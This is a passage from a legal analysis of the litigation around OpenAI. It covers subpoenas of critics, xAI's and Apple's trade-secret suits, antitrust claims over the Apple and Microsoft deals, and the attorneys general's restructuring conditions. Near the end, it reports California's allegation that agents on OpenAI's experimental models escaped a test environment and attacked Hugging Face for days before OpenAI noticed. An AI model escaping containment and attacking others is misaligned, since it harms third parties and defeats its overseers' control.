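In 2025 OpenAI used the same litigation to subpoena at least seven nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and in a federal case a party's lawyer can issue one without first asking the judge. The recipients included Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, and the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letter calling for a pause. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was behind the groups.

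Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote on X in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had served him with a subpoena from OpenAI at home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. By his account, OpenAI had already asked Encode about its funders and its contacts with Musk, and now wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. It also wanted his communications about SB 53, a bill on transparency at large AI companies that California legislators were still debating. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. He thought OpenAI was using Musk's lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

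Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked him to list every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public his group had talked to about the restructuring. He said he would happily have answered if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded the group.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as routine. He pointed out that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding, and said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with a competitor. If Encode had no relevant information, he said, it could say so. Kwon denied that the subpoena had anything to do with opposing SB 53. Josh Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great, and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so.

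The two questions in the 1993 test for lawsuits also suit a subpoena: whether OpenAI had reasonable grounds for its demands, and whether it wanted the information or wanted to burden the recipients. OpenAI had reasonable grounds to ask about Musk's money. It had accused him of a coordinated campaign, Encode had supported his request for an injunction, and the Future of Life Institute had received large gifts from him in earlier years. The demands for Calvin's exchanges with legislators and the Midas Project's press contacts are much harder to defend. They went far beyond funding, and the answers would have shown OpenAI how its critics worked and who talked to them. That does not prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone, since lawyers often ask for too much and expect to bargain. But a small nonprofit has to pay for that bargaining, which can have much the same effect as intimidation.

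Someone outside a case can object to a subpoena in writing, and the party that issued it must then go to a judge if it wants to enforce it. Calvin said Encode objected and OpenAI never replied, so by his account that dispute did not reach a judge. He also said a magistrate judge had criticised OpenAI's broader conduct in exchanging evidence with Musk.

In July 2025, while striking out some of OpenAI's defences, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that Musk and OpenAI "have repeatedly over-litigated this case", according to MLex's *OpenAI defenses in Musk lawsuit over nonprofit status narrowed by US judge* (2025). Law360 reports that OpenAI had attributed the number of its defences to Musk's expanding claims and had called his motion against them a tactic to frustrate discovery.

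### Mediation since the verdict

In June 2026 Musk and xAI decided not to amend their complaint again. The counterclaims and the antitrust claims went ahead unchanged, and on 1 July the judge sent the parties to mediation.

Her order requires each side to bring "representatives with full settlement authority" to every session, according to NDTV Profit, so that no one has to delay an agreement to consult someone absent. The talks are confidential, and the mediator, R. David Proctor, has to tell her only whether they took place and whether they resolved the case. If they fail and he becomes special master, Mondaq expects him to identify the main theories of liability and the legal questions that could decide the antitrust claims, and to schedule motions on them.

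Both sides have reasons to settle. Local News Matters reported that Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, wants to appeal the verdict without waiting for the remaining claims. Each claim still open gives the judge a reason to refuse. OpenAI is preparing to go public and would prefer to do so without a pending appeal that could reopen its restructuring. Its counterclaims are probably more useful to it as a concession in a settlement than as a source of damages.

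Neither side had announced a settlement by late November 2026.

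## Claims over hired staff, trade secrets and exclusive deals

Musk's companies have also sued OpenAI over hiring a rival's staff and signing deals with distributors and suppliers, both ordinary ways to compete. American law generally lets a company hire a competitor's engineers as long as it does not use them to obtain the competitor's secrets. It also allows exclusive contracts, unless they shut competitors out of too much of a market.

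### What an employee may take to a new job

Engineers who change employers can take the general skill they would pick up in any similar job, such as how to keep a large training run from crashing, but trade secrets belong to the company. A file with the exact settings xAI used to train Grok could be a trade secret. An engineer who had memorised those settings would have no more right to pass them on than one who had copied the file. Other knowledge is harder to classify, such as knowing that a promising method failed at xAI after three months of work.

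Employers in many states avoid the problem with non-compete agreements, in which staff promise not to work for a competitor for a period after leaving. California has refused to enforce nearly all of these since 1872. This is one reason Amodei, Sutskever and Murati could start rival laboratories so soon after leaving OpenAI.

Some courts outside California can reach a similar result without any contract. In 1995 a federal appeals court kept a PepsiCo manager out of a new job at Quaker Oats for several months, because he could hardly have planned Quaker's drinks business without drawing on what he knew of PepsiCo's. Lawyers call this theory inevitable disclosure. A California appeal court rejected it in 2002 because it would in effect turn an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete (Tishler, 2026, *XAI V. OpenAI*). Another held in 2010 that merely possessing a secret is not misappropriation.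 In California, then, a company cannot win just by showing that a former employee knows its secrets and now does the same work for a rival.

### xAI's suit over eight hires

According to xAI, eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in the summer of 2025. xAI sued OpenAI that September under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act. According to OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), xAI had to show that it owned a valid trade secret, that it had taken reasonable steps to protect it, and that OpenAI had acquired it by improper means or had disclosed or used it without consent. The statute also requires that the defendant knew, or had reason to know, that the information had reached it improperly.

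xAI had three ways to connect OpenAI to the employees' alleged conduct. It could show that OpenAI itself had received or used the secrets, that OpenAI had encouraged the employees to take them, or that the employees had used them in their work for OpenAI, for which an employer is generally liable. The table compares xAI's allegations with the gaps that OpenAI and Tishler identified.

| Person | What xAI alleged | What was missing |
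|---|---|---|
| Xuechen Li, engineer | Copied source code to a personal cloud account and then to his laptop; gave OpenAI a presentation containing secrets | He never worked at OpenAI, and xAI did not allege that he sent it the code |
| Jimmy Fraiture, engineer | Downloaded source code and other files before he moved | By xAI's own account, he deleted the code before he started at OpenAI |
| A senior finance executive | Took a data-centre expansion plan to a similar job at OpenAI | Facts showing that OpenAI received or used the plan |
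| Other hires | Had access to confidential information and joined OpenAI | Any act beyond changing jobs |

According to xAI, several of those who left had dealt with the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and had downloaded xAI material while negotiating their offers. The recruiter told Li that a link had been sent to him, which xAI believed led to cloud storage, and Li copied the source code the next day. OpenAI replied that the link led to personnel paperwork. It also pointed out that xAI accused Li of copying the code to his own account, not to OpenAI's.

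Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit on 24 February 2026, even assuming that its allegations were true. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight people who left at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

Sources differ on whether xAI had accused OpenAI of using the secrets. Beck Reed Riden, Tishler's law firm, reported that xAI had added a claim that OpenAI built xAI's methods into its own training systems. Tishler later wrote that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received or incorporated anything. xAI probably asserted the use only in general terms, without supporting facts, and a judge may disregard bare assertions.

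xAI had also weakened its own case against OpenAI by acting quickly against Li. It had obtained a court order that barred him from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed the deletion of its material, and OpenAI withdrew his job offer. Tishler points out that this protected the source code but left xAI unable to argue that Li had used it at OpenAI.

Lin gave xAI three weeks to amend its complaint. xAI asked for six months to look for evidence, a request that OpenAI called an attempt to "bully" former employees. Lin refused on 9 March on the grounds that xAI should have investigated the facts before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

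The new complaint focused on Li's presentation. xAI argued that OpenAI wanted to learn about Grok 4, released in July 2025, because the next version of ChatGPT "could not compete" with it on complex reasoning. It also said that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, and that Li understood these techniques.

On 15 June Lin dismissed the suit for good. She found it routine to ask job candidates about their work, and wrote that a different rule could "expose employers to liability any time they inquire about a candidate's past work" (Claims Journal). She also found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential. OpenAI had said in October 2025 that the evidence would prove the presentation never happened, but Lin did not have to decide whether it had (heise online, *AI secrets*).

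Her rule suits most interviews, since employers could hardly hire anyone if they couldn't discuss past work. It fits less well when two laboratories are racing to solve the same problem. An engineer can describe his experience of reinforcement learning without revealing a secret, but he may not be able to explain how his employer fixed a particular fault last month without revealing one. xAI's case would have been much stronger if it could have quoted an interview question of that kind.

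Even a plaintiff whose case reaches trial may struggle to prove that the defendant used its trade secret. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* calls this one of the thorniest difficulties in the field. Outsiders cannot see whether a training system contains a few hundred lines of someone else's code, and a court orders the defendant to open its systems only after the plaintiff has pleaded a plausible case. Tishler suggests that plaintiffs look for outside signs, such as an unexpected jump in capability or a suspiciously similar feature. These are weak signs in AI, because laboratories often arrive at similar methods independently and all of them improve quickly.

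xAI gave notice of an appeal in July. The Ninth Circuit will judge afresh whether the alleged facts make a plausible case, though it will give Lin more latitude over her refusal to allow another amendment. xAI's best argument is that the cluster of downloads, Signal messages and job offers deserved an inference in its favour. OpenAI can answer that Lin gave xAI a second chance and that it came back with a job interview.

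If the court revives the suit, the most useful evidence would be Li's slides, the interviewers' notes, the recruiter's full messages and computer logs showing whether xAI's files ever reached OpenAI's machines. xAI is suing Li separately, and he denies wrongdoing. That case could produce some of the same evidence, but xAI probably could not use it to sue OpenAI again if the dismissal stands.

### Apple v. OpenAI

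Apple's July 2026 suit accuses OpenAI's own people of taking part, an allegation Lin found missing from xAI's suit. Apple says that OpenAI employees used a stolen Apple laptop, exploited a bug to get into its shared network, and asked candidates who still worked at Apple to bring "actual parts" to interviews (Larson, *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions*). Logs from Apple's network and the interview records that Judge Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over should do much to establish whether this is true. OpenAI denies wrongdoing and says that its hardware chief, Tang Tan, told staff not to use other companies' confidential information. In August it asked Davila to dismiss the suit, using Apple's phrase "rotten to its core" to describe the complaint (Atkins (2026)).

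OpenAI filed counterclaims on 27 November that accuse Apple of much the same conduct. They concern the employee who spent six months at OpenAI and then returned to Apple. OpenAI now suspects that he joined to steal documents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*. OpenAI also alleges that he presented details of its unreleased product to senior Apple executives. Proving this would show that the new employer received the secret, which xAI could not show. Apple denies getting confidential information through him. The trial is due to start on 19 July 2027, according to *Apple vs OpenAI* (2026).

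OpenAI says that 400 people have left Apple to join it, and that Apple tries to trap the rest. It objects to a clause that bars departing employees from recruiting their former colleagues for a year. A California appeal court refused to enforce a similar clause in 2018, which gives OpenAI some support. OpenAI also accuses Apple of pressuring suppliers. It says one supplier moved its OpenAI work to the night shift to keep it apart from Apple's work, at extra cost to OpenAI. OpenAI is arguing that a powerful company is using its business relationships to exclude a newcomer, and Musk's companies make the same argument against OpenAI in Texas.

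### When an exclusive deal breaks the law

Exclusive deals keep a supplier, customer or investor from working with rivals. Most are lawful, and some help customers, since a supplier that is sure of a buyer can afford to build a factory for it. The Supreme Court set out how to judge them in 1961, in a dispute over an electric company's 20-year coal contract. In its modern form, the analysis has three main steps:

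1. **Market definition.** The plaintiff identifies the products that compete with each other. The usual test imagines one company controlling all of them and asks whether it could profitably raise prices a little, or let quality slip if the product is free. If too many chatbot users would turn to search engines instead, search engines belong in the market too.
2. **Market power.** The plaintiff shows that a company in the deal could raise prices or lower quality without losing many customers. A large and lasting market share is the usual evidence.
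3. **Foreclosure.** The plaintiff shows how much of the market the deal closes to rivals. A federal appeals court observed in 2001, in the government's case against Microsoft, that plaintiffs usually need about 40 to 50 percent. Judges also consider how long the deal lasts and whether rivals have other ways to reach customers.

Suppose a coffee roaster signs exclusive contracts with 10 of a city's 100 cafés. Other roasters can still sell to the remaining 90, so the contracts probably do no harm. If the roaster instead signs 60 cafés for ten years, a new roaster may never sell enough to cover its costs. The first roaster could still defend the contracts by showing that they benefit coffee drinkers in a way that less restrictive contracts would not.

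A private plaintiff must also show that the loss of competition caused its harm. A company that lost sales because its product was worse cannot blame a rival's contracts for the loss.

### ChatGPT on the iPhone

Apple and OpenAI announced in 2024 that they would build ChatGPT into Apple's devices, letting Siri, Apple's voice assistant, pass questions to it. X Corp and xAI complain that Siri has no such link to Grok. In their August 2025 complaint, they put Apple's share of US smartphones at 65 percent and OpenAI's share of generative AI chatbots at 80 percent, according to JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit*. They also accused Apple of pushing X and rival chatbots down in its App Store. Gibson Dunn's *Texas Antitrust 2025 Year-End Update* describes a further theory, that Apple tied Siri's chatbot functions to ChatGPT. In antitrust law, a seller ties two products when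 it makes customers who want one take the other as well.

The main factual dispute is whether the deal was exclusive. Apple told the court that the agreement is "expressly not exclusive" and that it was widely known to be planning partnerships with other chatbots (MLex's *Apple moves to dismiss X Corp.'s US antitrust claims over OpenAI agreement* (2025)). OpenAI added that materials in the plaintiffs' complaint contradicted the claim of exclusivity. On 13 November 2025, Judge Pittman refused to dismiss the suit, but he warned that his brief order was not a judgment on the merits (Reuters' *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now* (2025)). He thought the arguments were better suited to summary judgment, after both sides had gathered evidence.

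A contract that allows other partners can still work as an exclusive one if the parties treat it that way, so Apple's records of its talks with other chatbot makers would matter more than the word "exclusive". Musk's companies would have a real case if Apple turned Grok away to protect OpenAI, for instance because OpenAI offered better terms for as long as it was the only partner, but a very weak one if Apple found Grok unready or unsuitable.

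Musk's companies also have to show that the deal closed a large enough part of the market, and their own figures make this difficult. The deal closes only questions asked through Siri to Grok, since iPhone owners can download Grok's app or open it in a browser. If everyone used chatbots only on phones, and equally often, the deal would foreclose a share of the market equal to s × u, where s is the iPhone's share of smartphones and u is the fraction of iPhone users' chatbot questions that go through Siri. If s is 65 percent and u is 10 percent, the foreclosed share is 6.5 percent. For it to reach 40 percent, u would have to be about 62 percent. The true share is lower for any given u, because people also use chatbots on computers and older iPhones cannot run Apple's AI features.

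The plaintiffs could answer that being the default on the phone is worth more than the questions it brings in, because it makes ChatGPT a habit and gives OpenAI data that improve its models. Apple's and OpenAI's usage figures would test this. If iPhone owners started using ChatGPT much more after the integration, and owners of other phones did not, the default probably mattered.

xAI's arguments in two courts about OpenAI's market position are in some tension. In Texas it describes OpenAI as a monopolist, while in San Francisco it told Judge Lin that the next version of ChatGPT could not compete with Grok on complex reasoning. Both could be true, since a company that keeps 80 percent of users with a weaker product might owe its position to distribution deals. But users may also prefer ChatGPT for reasons unrelated to Apple. OpenAI told Lin that xAI was "failing in the marketplace", and it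 would have to persuade a Texas jury that its deal with Apple was not the reason.

In February 2026 OpenAI (2026) accused X and xAI of destroying evidence and asked for a court order to stop it. In June it pressed for Musk's emails after X and xAI had objected to an order to produce them. X also called the defendants' request for more witness testimony "simply opportunism at its most brazen" (PYMNTS's *Musk Emails Take Center Stage in X's Antitrust Suit*). The emails could be important if they show what Musk privately thought was holding Grok back.

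Apple, the defendant that controls the iPhone, settled on 14 September. OpenAI wanted to see the terms partly to support its argument that the ChatGPT deal had never kept Apple from talking to competitors. An agreement to add Grok to Siri, for example, would have supported that argument. The court refused within days, finding the settlement irrelevant to the claims against OpenAI (Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*). The ruling is understandable, since the terms Apple accepted in 2026 to end a lawsuit are weak evidence of what it agreed to in 2024.

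OpenAI now carries more of the risk. Federal antitrust law triples a winning plaintiff's damages and makes each party to an unlawful agreement liable for the full amount. If a jury found a $1 billion loss, OpenAI could owe $3 billion, minus whatever Apple had paid, and it could not make Apple contribute.

OpenAI has asked Pittman for judgment on the ground that the integration was never exclusive. *X Says OpenAI Can't Nix IPhone Placement Antitrust Case* (Koenig, 2026) reports that Musk's companies replied on 21 October that exclusivity and the extent of foreclosure are factual disputes for a jury. To get a jury trial, they need documents or witnesses that contradict the contract. Pittman had not ruled by late November. If the case survives, the trial will start on 15 March 2027. Pittman has allowed three or four days for it, which is very little time to teach jurors how to define a market.

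### OpenAI, its investors and Microsoft

The antitrust claims in Musk v. Altman concern OpenAI's dealings with its investors and Microsoft. In the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), Musk and xAI reserved the right to update their allegations at the start of this phase, but they did not do so. They allege several restraints, each of which would affect different companies.

Musk claims that OpenAI and Microsoft made deals to keep investors from funding rivals such as xAI (Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit*). The relevant market is the one for investment capital. If OpenAI only stopped sharing confidential plans with investors who backed a competitor, it was protecting its secrets, which courts generally accept. A ban on backing named competitors would be harder to defend. Even with such a ban, rivals have still been able to raise money. Safe Superintelligence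 and Thinking Machines both raised large sums within months, and xAI has SpaceX behind it. To win, Musk would need the written terms, an investor who stayed away from xAI because of them, and evidence that xAI could not raise the money elsewhere on similar terms.

Musk's complaint about Microsoft's exclusive licence has a different weakness. A developer may usually choose who uses its technology and rarely has a duty to share it with competitors. xAI also trains its own models, so it did not need OpenAI's. A software company that wanted to build on an OpenAI model but could only get it through Microsoft would have a more natural complaint. Its claim would depend on the licence terms and on whether such companies had good alternatives at the time.

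Microsoft's exclusive role as OpenAI's supplier of computing power could have shut out other cloud companies that wanted OpenAI's business. It is less clear how this hurt xAI, whose parent company has enough computing capacity to sell some to Anthropic. xAI would have to show that the arrangement raised the price of computing power or left less of it for others. The exclusivity has loosened, since OpenAI now buys from Cerebras too, but Musk could still claim for past harm.

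ChatGPT subscribers have sued Microsoft over the same arrangement, arguing that it undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. In September 2026 a federal judge in California threw out their antitrust claim, although Microsoft failed to move the rest of the case to private arbitration (Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*). The decision does not bind Judge Gonzalez Rogers, but it is not encouraging for Musk.

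Musk's claim about shared board members, which failed before the trial, relied on a 1914 federal statute that forbids the same person to serve as a director or officer of two competing companies. Someone who sits on both boards can pass on plans or discourage one company from challenging the other. Musk named Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director who was also on OpenAI's board, and Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft executive who joined OpenAI's board as a non-voting member after the 2023 crisis. Hoffman left OpenAI's board in 2023 to avoid conflicts with his own start-up, Inflection. Templeton lost her seat months after joining, while US antitrust enforcers were raising concerns about such arrangements (Fortune (2025)). Minutes showing that either of them influenced how OpenAI competed with Microsoft could still help Musk show that the two companies worked too closely.

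The dispute also extends to pricing and advertising, according to Mondaq. If Musk is claiming that OpenAI charges too little, he would have to show that its prices are below cost and that it has a realistic chance of recovering its losses later by raising prices. To prove false advertising, he would have to show that OpenAI made a specific untrue statement to customers and that xAI lost business as a result.

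Gonzalez Rogers has doubted the whole group of claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI. On the day of the verdict, she had similarly said that one lesson of the trial was that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry". MLex reported then that the testimony about this competition would not make Musk's antitrust case any easier to prove. Her point applies mainly to the market for AI models. Companies can compete fiercely on models while a few suppliers control the chips and data centres they all need, and a deal can restrain competition for investors' money even if chatbots keep improving rapidly.

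Still, her doubt is reasonable given what Musk has alleged so far. If OpenAI's share of chatbot use fell while its deals with Microsoft were in force, the deals can hardly have protected a monopoly. If its share held steady while rivals with comparable models failed to gain users, he could argue that the deals might explain why. Market shares over several years, prices, and the experience of new entrants would be better evidence of the deals' effect than the companies' descriptions of each other at trial.

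Prasad Krishnamurthy, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the larger antitrust question is whether leading AI companies will remain independent competitors or come to depend on technology giants for money and computing power (Bloomberg Law's *Musk–OpenAI Fight Signals AI Antitrust Battle* (2026)). OpenAI had to raise billions to compete with Google, and the companies able to supply that much already dominate other technology markets. xAI is a poor plaintiff to raise this concern because its wealthy parent company has its own data centres. A small laboratory that could not get computing power would be a better one. But Swift and Wilts wrote in July 2026 that Musk appeared to be the only private litigant to have brought a broad challenge to these alliances (*Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*).

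## Who can hold OpenAI to its charitable purpose

Musk may be the only private plaintiff to have broadly challenged the big AI alliances under antitrust law, but former employees, labour leaders, foundations and watchdog groups also objected to OpenAI's conduct as a charity. They took their complaints to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general let OpenAI restructure in October 2025 on conditions they had negotiated, almost seven months before the jury rejected Musk's claims.

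### Why the job falls to the state

A charity has no owners who could sue over a misuse of its money, and the people it serves are usually too numerous or too hard to identify to sue for themselves, so state law makes the attorney general responsible for enforcement. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, where Attorney General Kathy Jennings represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. For OpenAI, those beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI also deals with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business in California, according to the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI.

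Attorneys general also have divided loyalties. The first condition in California's memorandum is that OpenAI keep its headquarters in the state, and the preamble discusses jobs and tax revenue at length. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that investors had put $366 billion of venture capital into California's AI industry in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. An official who wants to keep a big employer in the state and also has to police it has what Thompson's followers would call a conflict of obligation.

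A competitor who sues has a simpler conflict of interest, because he gains if the charity's business suffers. He also needs standing, which Musk got only because he had been a donor. He can drop or settle the case on terms that suit him, as Musk's companies did with Apple in Texas. An attorney general who did that would at least have to explain it to voters. A competitor's advantages are money, inside knowledge and a strong reason to keep investigating.

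Musk tried to bring California into his case, but Attorney General Rob Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him from it, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). Bonta cited the Eleventh Amendment, which shields states from most suits in federal court, and argued that the complaint stated no valid claim against him. He continued his own investigation. The May 2026 verdict does not restrict him, because it concerned what Musk knew and when. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over charitable property, compared with the three years Musk had.

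### From the first plan to the final form

OpenAI's first plan would have made the nonprofit a rich shareholder with no control over the business or its technology. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news of the plan appeared, and OpenAI published the plan that December.

On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI replied in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions". By then it had already conceded the main point, announcing on 5 May that the nonprofit would keep control and that the business would become a public benefit corporation. Altman acknowledged that it would "maybe be easier" to raise money as a "fully normal company", according to Fortune (2025).

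The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of OpenAI Group PBC and Microsoft about 27 percent, leaving roughly 47 percent for employees and other investors. The Foundation's power over the board comes from a special class of shares and does not depend on its 26 percent stake.

The new form also removed the ceiling on investors' returns, and it is not obvious whether the charity gained or lost as a result. Suppose the business pays out a total of V over its lifetime and the old ceiling was C. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have received nothing until payouts reached C and everything after that, or V − C in total. Now it gets 0.26V, so the old terms were better for the charity if V is larger than C/0.74. With a ceiling of $250 billion, they were better for any total above about $338 billion. If OpenAI eventually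 paid out $1 trillion, the charity would have received $750 billion under the old terms with that ceiling, and $260 billion under the new ones. But the ceiling was at least $250 billion, and Microsoft's part of it was rising by 20 percent a year. If the total ceiling had passed $740 billion, the new terms would be better even at $1 trillion.

To judge whether this exchange was fair, Jennings hired her own lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. Bonta relied partly on OpenAI's assurance that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's announcement gives the figures behind that conclusion. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had urged both officials in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* to reject an earlier version with a $100 billion stake, arguing that OpenAI had in practice been a for-profit since at least November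 2023.

### The conditions

California's and Delaware's conditions overlap a good deal. California's are in a signed agreement with OpenAI. Delaware issued a "Statement of No Objection" after securing commitments, which it listed in its announcement.

| Subject | California | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Board of the business | Nonprofit alone appoints directors and can remove them | Same |
| Safety and security decisions | Directors may consider only the mission | Same |
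| Safety and Security Committee | Belongs to the nonprofit; can halt a release; has a contractual right of approval | Belongs to the nonprofit; can halt a release |
| Separate directors | Within a year, the committee's chair and at least one other sit only on the nonprofit's board | Same |
| Notice to the attorney general | 21 days before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, of mission or of its right to appoint directors, or to a move out of California | Advance notice of significant changes in governance |
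| Monitoring | Yearly public report; regular meetings with the attorney general's office | None listed |

The nonprofit's control comes from its Class N shares, the only ones that elect the directors. As long as it holds them, the business needs its written approval to sell the company, change the mission or create other shares with a vote on directors. An investor therefore cannot gain control by buying other shares. But the nonprofit's board can decide to give up the Class N shares. If it did, Bonta would get at least 21 days' notice and could hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the change. He could not veto it and would have to go to court to stop it.

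The safety rule is stricter than the ordinary law on public benefit corporations, which lets directors weigh the mission against shareholders' returns. OpenAI's directors may not consider returns when they decide a question of safety or security. The rule's effect depends largely on which decisions count as safety or security questions, and the directors will often be the ones who classify them. Releasing a model a month early, for example, is both a commercial decision and a decision about testing.

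The committee has the more concrete power, since it can stop a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the business's board meetings and receives the same information as the directors, but cannot be a director himself.

Critics doubt that the two boards are separate enough for any of this to matter. The conditions require only two of the nonprofit's directors to stay off the company's board, so the rest may serve on both. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", since he saw no evidence that it had ever made the business follow its values. The one piece of counterevidence, the dismissal of Altman in 2023, supports Weissman's view more than it undermines it, because the directors had full legal power over the business and still lost the dispute within days.

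California requires most of the business's directors to be independent, but *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* points out that, apart from the ban on employees and managers, the business's own board decides who qualifies. The article considers the new arrangement weaker than the old one, in which decisions were at least in theory free of profit pressure. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from the campaign coalition Not For Private Gain, counts 20 concessions and calls the result a "substantial improvement" on the first plan, though still contrary to the charitable mission.

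California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under unfair competition and public nuisance law, not charity law, and the suit does not concern the restructuring. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the Foundation and the business as defendants over an incident in July, when agents running on OpenAI's experimental models got out of a test environment and attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Bonta wants a judge to change OpenAI's practices and take away any profits from them. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Musk's donations play no part in these claims, and a win for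 the state would not show that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The allegations do bear on how well the 2025 conditions work, because a committee cannot halt an attack the company has not noticed, and by the state's account OpenAI learned of this one from Hugging Face days later.

Four days earlier, four nonprofits had asked the same court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI's corporate group from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

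### What Musk's suit can take credit for

The best case for the suit is the evidence it produced. Without the suit, the public would probably not have seen Brockman's journal, the size of his stake, the list of Altman's investments or Murati's sworn account of the safety review. The attorneys general could demand documents but did not have to publish them. During the trial, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta to revisit his agreement because of what witnesses had revealed (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026).

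That request has some legal basis. Bonta promised not to object on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate information and omitted no facts material to his review, and he reserved all his rights. If the trial showed that OpenAI had withheld something important from him, he could argue that the promise no longer bound him. The coalition would need to compare the trial exhibits with what OpenAI gave his office. Much of the most embarrassing evidence, such as the journal, is about 2017, and he may have thought it had little to do with a restructuring eight years later.

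It is harder to credit Musk with OpenAI's change of plan in May 2025, although the timing supports his case. Two months earlier, Judge Gonzalez Rogers had called his central claim a toss-up and offered an early trial, which must have worried investors. His takeover bid had also put a public price on the nonprofit's assets, and the stake the nonprofit received in October was worth more than the bid.

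The attorneys general had more direct leverage over OpenAI than Musk did. The company stood to lose billions of dollars in promised funding if it did not finish restructuring by the end of 2025. Musk's trial was not due until the following spring, and the judge had refused to stop the restructuring in the meantime, but Jennings or Bonta could have gone to court before it closed. Musk did not ask for a second injunction when OpenAI disclosed the terms in September 2025, and neither official credits him. The Delaware announcement says the change followed "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but their account fits the dates.

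Jennings says she was reacting to news of OpenAI's plan, which suggests she would have acted without Musk. It is less clear whether Bonta would have. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said his investigation had taken a year and a half, which would put its start in about April 2024, a few weeks after Musk's first suit and before the plan was public. He was probably rounding. If he was not, Musk's suit may have helped to prompt the investigation, but only his office's files would show that. The civil society groups would have objected anyway, because their complaint was about the loss of the nonprofit's control and not about anything OpenAI had promised Musk.

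The suit also cost some of those groups time and money, because the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed needed lawyers while the attorneys general were still negotiating. The Foundation owns about a quarter of the business, so it indirectly bears about a quarter of the business's legal defense costs.

Musk was also a poor guardian for the charity because of his own interests. He wanted a majority of the for-profit company in 2017, tried to buy the nonprofit's assets in February 2025, and until April 2026 sought up to $109 billion from OpenAI for himself. He still brought true facts to light. He would have been a bad person to decide what happened next, but his final list of remedies left that to a judge.

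Musk's suit deserves credit for the public record and for a ruling that a donor in his position may sue, though higher courts have not yet tested that ruling. The attorneys general secured the nonprofit's control, the safety committee's powers and the notice rules. That assessment would change if messages showed that OpenAI's executives or its investors had named Musk's suit as a reason to keep the nonprofit in charge.

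### How Anthropic and xAI set themselves up

Anthropic's founders were never bound by a charitable purpose, but they created their own substitute. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a form that does not make directors answer to the public. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published in 2023, describes a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They hold a special class of shares, Class T, that lets them elect and remove some of the directors, and eventually a majority. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors. Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the majority required grows with the Trust's power.

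Anthropic went public in November 2026 and expected to keep about $117 billion of the money it raised (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Its prospectus gave the seven co-founders control alongside the Trust. A company they own holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors the Trust does not choose (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). Outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders on those matters or the trustees on other matters.

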